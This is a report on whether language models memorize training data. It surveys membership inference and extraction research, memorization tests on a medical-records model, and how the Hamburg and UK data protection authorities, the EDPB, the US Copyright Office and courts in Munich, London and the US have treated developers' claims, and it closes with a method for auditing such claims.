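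Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, becomes much easier when the model has been fine-tuned. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The attack looks at the tokens the model predicts wrongly, because the model still gives the correct token a higher probability if it trained on the text. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the attack identified 66.3 percent of the training texts, compared with 17.5 percent for the best earlier attack. Its AUC was 0.98. Unlike LiRA, it does not require training reference models, so it also takes little compute. The texts were not personal, but the attack may also work on personal data such as customer complaints.

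Fine-tuned models can also output personal data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on clinical data regenerated protected health information. As in Tirumala and colleagues' experiments, memorization could increase before signs of overfitting appeared. Much of what the models had memorized in an earlier round of medical training also survived fine-tuning, so later fine-tuning on harmless data is not a dependable way to remove it.

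*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compared four defenses against leakage. Differential privacy greatly reduced leakage in some settings but could make training unstable. Methods applied after training generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently.

The risk also varies from person to person. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, in which the attack barely beat chance overall but could tell almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used in training. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. This result resembles Carlini and colleagues' hypothetical Attack A. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found the same pattern in much simpler classifiers, which consistently leaked more about minority subgroups.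 A developer who reported only the average for either kind of model would miss the people at greatest risk.

According to *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), most privacy tests of clinical language models mainly study attackers who already have part of a patient's notes. This makes the results hard to apply to attackers who know less. A neighbor who knows only the patient's name and age would probably recover less than the tests suggest, while an insurer with an old referral letter might recover as much.

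### Harmful and harmless recall in health records

The developers and trade associations that argued from generality in the filings described earlier addressed patent, copyright and data protection authorities and EU legislators, not health regulators. A developer could make the same argument about a model trained on many patients' records, that it learns medicine and not individual histories. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, built tests that can check this claim.

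Some foundation models train on sequences of standard codes for the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results in patients' records. They are useful because they can predict what is likely to come next in a record, so a correct prediction is not necessarily a leak. If a 36-year-old has a cough and is losing weight, a good model should suggest tuberculosis. But if the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis because a patient in its training data with the same record had the disease, it has revealed private information.

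The researchers tried six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records without patients' names.

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Does the model continue a record the way the real one continues? | More closely when the prompt includes more of the record, but the best matches were mostly routine laboratory codes |
| Sensitivity | Does it predict a sensitive diagnosis that is absent from the prompt? | Never from basic demographic details alone, but sometimes from longer prompts |
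| Probing | Can a classifier find sensitive diagnoses in the model's internal representation of a record? | No better than chance |
| Membership | Does the model respond differently to patients in its training data? | No statistically significant difference |
| Perturbation | Does a sensitive prediction change when the patient's age does? | Stable at similar ages in the two main examples |
| Subgroup | Are patients with rare conditions or aged over 85 more exposed? | Two rare diagnoses needed further investigation |

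In the sensitivity test, the researchers removed every code directly related to the sensitive condition from the prompt, sampled hundreds of continuations, and flagged a patient if more than 30 percent of the continuations included the condition. Using the first 50 codes of each record, the test flagged 202 patients for a mental health diagnosis. About 72 percent of them had one, compared with about 6 percent of all patients, but the test missed almost nine in ten of the patients with a diagnosis.

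A success rate of 72 percent could come from memorization or from sound medical inference, and individual cases supported different explanations. One flagged record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV, so there was a medical basis for predicting HIV. In another, the prompt contained little more than the fact that a 48-year-old with a history of falls had visited the emergency department and gone home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its continuations, and the researchers marked the case for further testing.

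The perturbation test changes one personal detail in a prompt and leaves the rest alone. If a prediction disappears when the patient is made a year older, the model was probably recalling one person. Predictions for a patient with hepatitis C and another with alcohol abuse changed little at nearby ages, which suggests that the model was using general patterns. However, the test can miss memorization, because a model that identified a patient from an unusual sequence of codes might make the same prediction at any age. Comparing predictions for patients in the training data with predictions for similar patients outside it would distinguish recall from inference more directly.

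The results are mostly reassuring, but they cover one model and one collection of records. In the subgroup test, the two rare diagnoses of concern were dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode. Both diagnoses already point strongly to substance abuse or a mental health condition, so the model may have been making an obvious inference. Tonekaboni and colleagues still advise extra caution with small groups. Patients over 85 make up about 5 percent of the collection. If the model leaked one of their records, someone who knew the patient's age and a rare diagnosis might be able to identify the patient, even without a name.

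## How authorities and courts have treated the claims

Of the developers' five claims, authorities and courts have most closely examined the claim that a model contains no copies of its training data. Hamburg's data protection authority accepted it for all language models in 2024, and an English judge accepted it for one image generator in 2025. The EU's data protection authorities, the U.S. Copyright Office and a court in Munich treated it as a question to be settled with evidence about each model. These differences come from both the evidence and the law.

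### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a language model contains such data, a company processes that data just by storing the model on its server, and people can demand access, correction or erasure. If the model contains none, those rights cover only what users type into a chatbot and what it outputs.

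The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Discussion Paper* (2024), which the authority published to stimulate debate, takes the second view. It draws three conclusions:

1. Storing a language model is not processing of personal data, because the model stores none.
2. People can therefore direct their rights at a chatbot's input and output, but not at the model.
3. Developers must obey the GDPR when they train on personal data, but a violation at that stage does not make later use of the model unlawful.

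The authority's reasoning starts with how software splits text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. The model then learns how tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority regards this as a fact about language, not about Mia Müller. It contrasts tokens with the items that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as internet addresses, vehicle identification numbers and exam answers. Each of those serves to identify or describe a particular person, and in the authority's view neither tokens nor the learned relationships between them do.

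Müller is an unusually favorable example for the argument because it is a very common German surname, so a model learns from many texts to put "ller" after "Mü". It learns the Chicago piano tuner's phone number from only one page. A model that gives each digit of her number a probability of 0.99 has also learned a relationship between tokens, but that relationship concerns one person. The point about fragments would also imply that an ordinary text file can't identify anyone, since it is a series of numbered characters, none of which identifies anyone by itself.

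The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data, but discounted this evidence for several reasons. It said that output can match training data by coincidence and that reproduction typically requires a targeted attack. The Court of Justice counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and takes no disproportionate effort, and the authority thought that attacks on language models might meet neither condition. They require expertise, an attacker needs the training data to check the results, and overcoming a developer's safeguards might be a crime under German law. One attack recovered text from ChatGPT for about $200, but the authority objected in a footnote that this sum covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

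The first reason has some support. When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts that gave away part of an email address or phone number, the models they tested recovered almost none of the addresses or numbers. The argument about effort is weaker because an attacker's task is different from a researcher's. A researcher needs the training data to count memorized items, but a stalker can check the piano tuner's number by calling it. Some leaks also take little skill to produce. GPT-J produced real Enron email addresses when prompted with an empty email header.

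The Hamburg authority doubted that text extractable from a language model legally counts as stored personal data. It still advised organizations that run a model on their own servers to keep the developer's safeguards against extraction and add their own filters.

Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in October 2023. According to the Hamburg paper, the authority compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results. The comparison works for patterns that appear in many people's data. But a statistical table can expose someone if one of its categories contains only one person.

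#### The critics

Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the Hamburg finding controversial within weeks. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, contrary to that finding, that personal information keeps its legal status when it is public, so a model that memorizes it from the web may itself be personal data.

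A third position is that the answer depends on the application as well as the model. In *Part 19* of a series on AI, the law firm VISCHER treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would identify a person. On this approach, the same model could raise the problem in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices.

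Hamburg's view is more practical for companies than the stricter view that Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* compares it with. Under the stricter view, a company must find out before using a language model whether personal data can be extracted from it and, if so, whether the developer trained it lawfully. The law firm expects this to take considerable effort. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, can hardly audit the web pages used to train it. This difficulty is a reason to make the developer responsible for the checks, but it isn't evidence about whether the model contains personal data.

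### The ICO's reply to developers

The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, answered similar arguments in December 2024, after hearing from 192 organizations and 22 members of the public. It said the law applies whether or not developers intend to process personal data, in reply to those who had said any such processing was incidental.

Some developers told the ICO that their models do not "store" personal data. The ICO replied that it had stated in its guidance since 2020 that models can contain such data. It added that generative models may embed training data in a retrievable form, which has particular implications for models that anyone can download. The ICO did not find that any named model contained personal data, and it called for more research on when and how the risk arises.

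The ICO's 2020 guidance relied partly on membership inference attacks. For broad language models, these attacks are weak evidence for the ICO's position, because they do little better than chance on most of the models' training text. Extraction results are better evidence for it.

The ICO also clarified that UK law protects personal data, a broader category than the "personally identifiable information" on which many organizations had concentrated, a term common in the United States. A developer could filter out every phone number, or pass a test that looks only for email addresses and phone numbers, and still have a model that discloses a named person's illness.

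Developers had argued that they could not train generative models without the quantity and variety of data that web scraping provides. The ICO at first thought this was likely true for most such training. After publishers and others described alternatives, such as licensing data that people had knowingly provided, it now expects developers to show why other methods are unsuitable. The ICO was deciding whether scraping was necessary, not whether a broadly trained model is safe. A developer that proved it needed data from the whole web could still have to deal with what its model memorized from that data.

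The ICO similarly said that developers who rely on terms of use must show that the terms contain effective data protection requirements and that customers comply with them. OpenAI had cited terms of use to EU officials as one of its controls on GPT-3.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority noted that national authorities had no common position and asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, to settle the matter. The Irish authority's first question was whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concludes that such a model does not always fall outside it.

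The board reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Although these are mathematical objects that differ from the original data, they may still retain its information, and someone may be able to extract it. The board added that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This directly answers the argument from tokens, because software can turn the encoded form back into a name and a number.

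Some models fail at once. A model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings in order to imitate that voice cannot be anonymous, because supplying information about the person is its purpose. For all other models trained on personal data, the EDPB set two conditions. Taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, both of these must be insignificant:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
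2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The first condition matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can avoid the developer's output filters.

The EDPB also required each likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject," meaning every person whose data the developer used. A low average rate of memorization therefore cannot establish that a model is anonymous. For example, if a model's training data mention ten million people and users can obtain the correct phone numbers of 1,000 of them, the average risk is one in 10,000. The model still fails the test because the risk to those 1,000 people is high.

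The opinion gives no number for "insignificant" but lists factors an authority should consider, including how unusual the training records are, who has access to the model, what other information an attacker might hold, the cost and time an attack would take, and likely advances in technology. An internal model that only employees can reach may need less testing than one released to the public, though authorities should also consider accidental disclosure. The effort an attack requires therefore matters, as it did in Hamburg, but the authority has to assess it for each model instead of assuming that every attack is impractical.

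Inaccurate details can also count as personal data. The board wrote that people may be able to extract personal data that are wrong because the model inferred them statistically. A test for exact copies would miss these errors.

#### The evidence that authorities should request

The EDPB listed the kinds of evidence a developer might offer to support a claim that its model is anonymous. It said that the list is neither compulsory nor complete, and that no item on it is conclusive.

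| Kind of evidence | What an authority should look for |
|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Steps to avoid collecting personal data, and exclusion of unsuitable sources |
| Preparation of data | Filtering, limits on the amount of personal data, and use of anonymous or pseudonymous data where possible |
| Training method | Measures against overfitting and, "crucially," effective privacy techniques such as differential privacy |
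| Controls on output | Measures that make personal data harder to obtain by querying, even if they do nothing against direct extraction |
| Audits | Code reviews, and analysis of whether the chosen measures suit the risk |
| Tests | Attempts at membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction of training data, with details of who ran them, when and how |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the ratio of training data to parameters, test results and remaining risks |

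Two of the developers' arguments appear here in weaker form. Avoiding overfitting is one of many facts in a developer's favor, but it doesn't prove that a model does not copy. The best theoretical case for dilution rests on the ratio of training data to parameters, which the EDPB wants to see together with an analysis of its effect on the model. Because the ratio is the same for everyone in the data, it can't show on its own that any particular person is protected.

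Under the opinion, if a model resists well-known attacks in tests, the developer can treat this as evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

The burden of proof may matter more than any item in the table. If an authority reviews the documentation and still can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find that the developer failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A developer that offers only a general argument could therefore be in breach even if no one has extracted personal data from its model.

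#### When the training was unlawful

The EDPB also departed from Hamburg's third conclusion. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model retains personal data, the violation may affect the lawfulness of later use, depending on the case. A company that deploys someone else's model should have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance by checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of that operation.

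Developers have a lot to gain from a finding that a model is anonymous, because it can free the finished model from the consequences of how they obtained the data. Authorities therefore have good reason not to make that finding on the developer's word.

National authorities must take the opinion into account but still decide each case themselves. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, built on it in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which was open until August 31, 2025. In guidance issued the same year, France's authority, the CNIL, expects developers to document an analysis of whether their model is anonymous and, in many cases, to test this by attacking the model themselves. The CNIL also accepts that robust filters around a model can sometimes take a particular service outside the GDPR even if the model contains personal data. This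 resembles VISCHER's approach, in which the result also depends on the application.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information would be personal data only for an organization that could itself reasonably identify the person. This might help a company that uses a model without knowing what the model has memorized. It would help less in a case like the piano tuner's, where the output pairs a name with a number and so identifies the person to anyone who reads it.

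### The U.S. Copyright Office on copies in weights

The U.S. Copyright Office heard two extreme positions on model weights and accepted neither as a rule for all models. The National Music Publishers' Association argued that a model is an "abstract agglomeration" of its training material and therefore a derivative work. TechNet, a technology trade association, replied that models do not show users any protected part of the original works.

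In its pre-publication report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office focused on what a given model can output. It reasoned that if a model can generate a close copy of a training work, and the prompt did not supply the work's expression, the weights must contain that expression in some form. The office saw a "strong argument" that copying those weights also copies the memorized work. US law defines a copy as something fixed from which people can perceive a work, directly or with a machine. Weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further, and software can display the memorized work. The office compared weights to JPEG files, which store pictures as numbers that describe waves.

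This reasoning also applies to companies that had no part in the training. The office cited a version of Llama 3 that people had downloaded more than six million times in a month. If the weights of such a model contain a novel, each download may infringe the novel's copyright, unless a defense such as fair use applies.

But the office also protected developers by treating a model's weights as an infringing copy of a work only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from it. Training on the work is not enough, so the question must be decided separately for each model and each work. In describing the technology, the office remarked that even one percent may not be trivial, but it did not base its legal conclusion on that figure.

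The office ran no tests of its own and relied on public comments and published research. It noted that how common memorization is depends on how broadly one defines it. If the definition includes reproducing a recognizable cartoon character, and not only making a near copy of one picture, memorization may be more common than the studies report.

### US courts before and after the report

The Copyright Office could draw on two early rulings that seemed to conflict. In November 2023 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by Richard Kadrey and other authors, called it "nonsensical" to claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works. In 2024 another judge, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, allowed artists to proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used Stable Diffusion. That judge did not think the claims should fail at that stage just because the model might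 contain the works only as mathematical representations.

The office reconciled the two rulings by noting that Kadrey and the other plaintiffs had not alleged that Llama could output copies of their books, while the artists had sufficiently alleged that protected parts of their works remained in the model. Both judges were deciding only whether a complaint was adequate, so neither had evidence about memorization to weigh. Developers read too much into the word "nonsensical" when they cite it as a finding about how models work.

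Two fuller rulings followed in June 2025, both holding that training was fair use on the records before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed in the authors' favor that Anthropic's models had memorized their books. The assumption did not change the result, because the authors did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic had put software between the model and the public to prevent that. The judge separately ruled against Anthropic over its library of pirated books, and the company later settled.

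In *Kadrey v. Meta*, by contrast, the court had evidence from experts who tried to make Llama reproduce text from its training data. Even with prompts designed for that purpose, they could not get more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown that the models harmed the market for their work, and he limited the decision to those plaintiffs.

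The finding about 50 words is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But they also found that the model had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, so the judge would have had very different evidence about Meta's models if J. K. Rowling had been a plaintiff. The ruling therefore can't support a general claim that Llama does not copy books.

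Some litigants have avoided the factual question of what a model contains. When music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, the company agreed to a court order requiring it to maintain safeguards against infringing output. The order protects the publishers against copies in conversations with Claude but does not resolve that question.

### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich regional court (LG München I) has examined the developers' claims in more detail than any other court. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The court decided the case on November 11, 2025, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*.

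In its defense, OpenAI repeated much of what it had told regulators. It said that its models do not store or copy specific training data, but reflect in their parameters what they have learned from the entire data set. It argued that probabilities arise only when the model processes a prompt, so no lyrics exist in the model beforehand. OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to fix. GEMA responded to the rarity argument by saying that memorization affects at least one percent of training data. Meta and a16z had used the same figure to reassure the Copyright Office.

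#### How the court established memorization

GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the verses. They used GPT-4 and versions of GPT-4o that they had set up as experts on song lyrics, with web search turned off. The chatbot's answers contained changes, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognizable.

The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, which most outsiders would struggle to establish. The court could therefore test for memorization by comparing the output with the original lyrics. This comparison is sufficient if the training data are known, the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. The court cited Carlini and colleagues' work on GPT-2 and Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay in support, and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex.

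OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the output. To show how easily a user can do this, it submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as supplying another word for "without breath," multiplying six by six and naming the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Together, the answers formed two lines from "Atemlos" and two from "36 Grad", another of the nine songs.

The court thought the riddle helped GEMA. It took 13 leading questions to steer the chatbot to four short lines, and those questions supplied nearly all of the information in the output. GEMA had only asked for songs by name, which gave the chatbot almost none of the information in its output.

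The court's test was still basic by the standards of recent research. It had no matched controls, such as a new song by the same writer, and the court did not examine the probabilities that the models assigned to the lyrics. A control would have made the proof stronger but probably would not have changed the result, because a model can't guess several verses of a song from its title.

#### Why memorized lyrics counted as copies

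It was enough for the court that the models could generate token sequences that recognizably reproduced the lyrics, so it did not need to decide how memorization works. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in any manner or form," and German courts count as a reproduction any physical fixation from which people can perceive a work, even indirectly. The court considered it irrelevant whether one says that a model stores lyrics or, in OpenAI's words, reflects what it learned.

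The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA would have to identify a distinct set of data within the model. It compared the models to MP3 files, which discard much of a recording, and to a kind of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture. Both are copies in law. Every digital file is only numbers, so the common objection that weights are only numbers does not distinguish them from these copies.

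OpenAI then relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court agreed that the exception applies to training in principle, but only to copies that a developer makes to carry out the analysis, such as those in its training set. It does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because they serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. On this reading, a developer that calls memorization unavoidable weakens its own case in Germany.

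OpenAI also made a version of the dilution claim in court. German law permits the use of a work as an insignificant accessory to something else, such as a picture in the background of a catalog photo. OpenAI argued that the nine lyrics were negligible compared with its entire training data. The court rejected this because the exception requires a main work to which the other is incidental, and OpenAI had not explained why a data set would be one. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a work is less likely to be memorized when it is a tiny part of the data, though the models could reproduce these nine lyrics despite their small share.

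The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs too, because prompts as simple as GEMA's did not shift control to the user. It ordered the companies to stop the infringements or face fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. It also ordered them to disclose their revenue from the infringements and to pay damages, with the amount still to be determined. It dismissed GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters had violated their personality rights.

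TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a law blog's first reaction, found some of the reasoning helpful and some unconvincing. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The EU's Court of Justice may settle the legal question for all member states. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case before that court, C-250/25, as likely to clarify the interpretation.

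#### The Suno ruling

The same court extended its approach to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's suit against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The case concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again found that memorization in the model is copying, heard research on extraction, and compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files.

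Because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the court also applied American law to the training. It discussed fair use over some 30 pages and rejected the defense, finding that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had taken them from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. In the Bartz case, the developer's legal trouble also came from how it had obtained the works.

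*Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, but according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), the court has not made a final decision on payments. The judgment was not yet final at the time, and OpenAI's appeal in the earlier case was still pending.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

One week before the ruling against OpenAI, the High Court in London reached what looked like the opposite result. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* treated the two decisions as evidence that the law was unsettled.

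Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. The main copyright question that remained was whether Stability had dealt in an "infringing copy" by making the finished model available in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it had not, because an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and she found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

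The judge made this finding without testing the model for memorized photographs. Getty had argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying, not because they stored its pictures. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues had extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, so it would be too broad to say that the model contains no copies of anything, but the judge had no such evidence for Getty's own photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy."

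### The EU's code of practice

EU regulators have acted on copying without deciding whether model weights are copies. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. Providers who sign the code's copyright chapter promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against such uses in the documentation.

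To satisfy the measure, a provider needs a safeguard and can't just argue that the breadth of its training data makes the risk low. But the measure sets no maximum rate of copying and prescribes no test. It also covers only output, so a filter may be enough even if the model has memorized a book.

### Where law and evidence explain the differences

| Body | What it had to decide | Evidence on memorization | View of the claim that models contain no copies |
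|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg authority, 2024 | Whether storing a language model is processing of personal data | An account of tokens, and published attacks | Accepted for all language models |
| UK authority, 2024 | Whether models can have data protection implications | Consultation responses and its own earlier guidance | Rejected as a general rule |
| European board, 2024 | When a model is anonymous | Published research, with documents and tests required in each case | Rejected as a general rule |
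| US Copyright Office, 2025 | When weights infringe copyright | Public comments and published research | Depends on the model and the work |
| US judge in *Bartz*, 2025 | Whether training was fair use | None needed, because the judge assumed memorization | Not decided |
| US judge in *Kadrey*, 2025 | Whether training was fair use | Attempts to extract the plaintiffs' books | Not decided |
| Munich court, 2025 | Whether two models contained nine lyrics | Output from simple prompts | Rejected for those lyrics |
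| High Court in London, 2025 | Whether one image model was an infringing copy | Technical evidence, with storage not in dispute | Accepted for that model |

The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In Munich, the parties disputed whether the models contained the lyrics, and GEMA had output showing that they did. In London, nobody asserted that the model stored the photographs. GEMA also sued over copies that OpenAI's models made on servers in Germany, while Getty's surviving claim was about dealing in an article made abroad. An English court might decide differently if it had evidence like GEMA's. However, The Freelance interprets the Suno judgment as directly contradicting Getty on whether a model copies what it learns, and an appeal court may have to decide which judgment is right on that point.

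The Munich court and American courts differ mostly in the defenses they allow. The Copyright Office and the Munich judges understood a copy in a model in nearly the same way, and both compared it to a JPEG file. But American judges can excuse such a copy as fair use, so Judge Alsup could assume complete memorization and still rule for the developer on training. The German exception does not apply if the work remains in the model. Evidence of memorization can therefore decide a case in Munich but make little difference in San Francisco, unless the copies reach users or damage the market for the work.

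Hamburg and the EDPB, however, disagreed under the same law and after considering much the same research. Both knew that attackers had extracted personal data from some models. Hamburg concluded that language models as a class fall outside the law, because their contents do not point to individuals and attacks take too much effort. The EDPB thought that this could be true of some models but not others, and that a developer who claims it of a particular model should have to prove it.

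## How a regulator can assess a reassurance

Suppose a developer tells a data protection authority that its new model is very unlikely to have memorized anything about any one person because it was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The developer offers no measurements, and the authority has to decide how much to rely on the claim.

Parts of a procedure for such cases already exist. The EDPB has told European authorities how to assess a claim that a model is anonymous. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984) has a policy on the evidence that advertisers need, and researchers have worked out how to test for memorization. Together they suggest six steps:

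1. Restate the claim as a prediction that a test could contradict.
2. Settle whether it covers an average or every item, which version of the model it covers, and what access an attacker has.
3. Check that the studies the developer cites support the claim.
4. Decide whether reasoning alone could establish it.
5. If not, test the model on training text and matched controls.
6. Accept only what the tests support.

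### Restating the claim

An auditor can't check "very unlikely", because the developer hasn't said how likely, for whom or by what method. A testable claim would be that version 2 of the model, given the 50 tokens before any private person's phone number, continues with the correct number less than once in a million attempts, even without an output filter. A single phone number that the model produces at least that often would disprove the claim.

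The claims in earlier filings can be restated in the same way. The numbers here are only examples.

| Claim | A version that a test could contradict |
|---|---|
| Each work contributes very little to the model | A model trained with the work gives its text no higher a probability than an otherwise identical model trained without it |
| The model contains no copy of its training data | No work on an agreed list has more than 1 percent of its text in passages that score above matched controls |
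| Memorization is extremely rare | With 50-token prompts, an auditor can extract fewer than 0.1 percent of randomly chosen training passages |
| More data means less risk | Of two models of the same size, the one with more training data memorizes fewer of the texts that appear equally often in both data sets |

A developer may reply that it meant something less strict, in which case it should say what it meant. Similarly, the FTC expects companies that make implied advertising claims to have evidence for any reasonable interpretation of their words, but not for outlandish ones.

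A regulator's decision determines whether the claim should cover an average or every item. An average rate can tell a copyright office something useful when it is advising on policy for all training. A data protection authority applying the EDPB's test for anonymity needs to know about the worst case, because the test protects each person in the data.

The claim must also name the version of the model it covers. Developers sell models in several sizes and update them often, and a result for the smallest may not hold for the largest, which has usually memorized more of its training data. The risk depends just as much on what access an attacker has. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as reuse or disclosure that the developer did not intend. A developer that relies on keeping its weights secret should therefore explain what an attacker could recover if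 the weights leaked.

### Checking the cited studies

If an advertiser writes "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects it to have at least the support it claims. A regulator can apply the same standard to a developer's footnotes without access to the model. It needs to check which model the researchers tested and on what text, whether their figure is an estimate or a minimum, and whether they drew the same conclusion as the developer.

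Meta and a16z would have done badly on this check. They cited a memorization rate of about one percent, but the researchers had published that figure as a minimum and drew a much less reassuring conclusion. An official could have discovered this by reading the paper.

Critics' citations need the same check. In their 2026 paper on matched controls, Cooper and colleagues note that litigants now often cite memorization research but don't always consider whether the evidence comes from a valid procedure or is strong enough to support their claims.

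### When reasoning is enough

An authority can accept two kinds of reassurance without testing attacks on the model. One is a proven privacy guarantee, such as differential privacy. The authority still has to check that the developer has implemented it correctly, that the guarantee is strong enough and that it protects the right unit, but does not have to guess which attacks people might try.

The other is proof that the data were never used in training. A model can't have memorized a hospital's records if it was never trained on them. This is hard to show. Deleting the piano tuner's web page is not enough if a business directory also lists her number, so the developer would have to search the training data for the number in every common format. It would also have to account for any earlier model it built on and any training text written by another model, since the number could have come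 from either.

A regulator can use the dilution claim to set testing priorities without treating it as proof. Given the results of the training experiments, an auditor with a limited budget should start with the largest version of the model, the most repeated text and any data the developer used for fine-tuning. The regulator could reasonably ask for less testing of text that appears only once in a very large data set.

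### Tests that can fail

Before seeing any results, an auditor should fix the whole procedure, including the prompts, the length of the passages and the threshold for a match. Otherwise the developer or a critic could keep changing the test until it gave the result they wanted.

Cooper and colleagues show why the test also needs controls. Another research group had proposed searching for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen text, and treating success as evidence that the model has memorized it. The method worked on Llama 2 13B with hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also worked when Cooper and colleagues tried a sentence that basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

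Good controls do not always exist. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so an auditor can't compare the old stories with a new one. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a looser match instead, such as other mysteries from outside the training data, and reporting the choice clearly. The looser match weakens the conclusion, but reporting it lets a regulator see what the conclusion is based on.

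### What a clean sample can rule out

The developer's 10 trillion tokens can be divided into 200 billion passages of 50 tokens. If an auditor could extract 0.1 percent of them, that would be 200 million passages, or about as much text as 100,000 novels. Models mostly memorize repeated text, so the number of different passages could be much smaller, and many of those could be harmless material such as software licenses.

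Now suppose the auditor tests 10,000 passages, chosen at random, and extracts none. A true rate of 0.1 percent would have produced about ten successes, so the auditor can safely reject that rate. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the r that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

For n = 10,000, r is about 0.03 percent. That still allows up to 60 million extractable passages.

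| Passages tested, with none extracted | Upper bound on the rate | Passages that could still be extractable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 600,000 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 6,000 |

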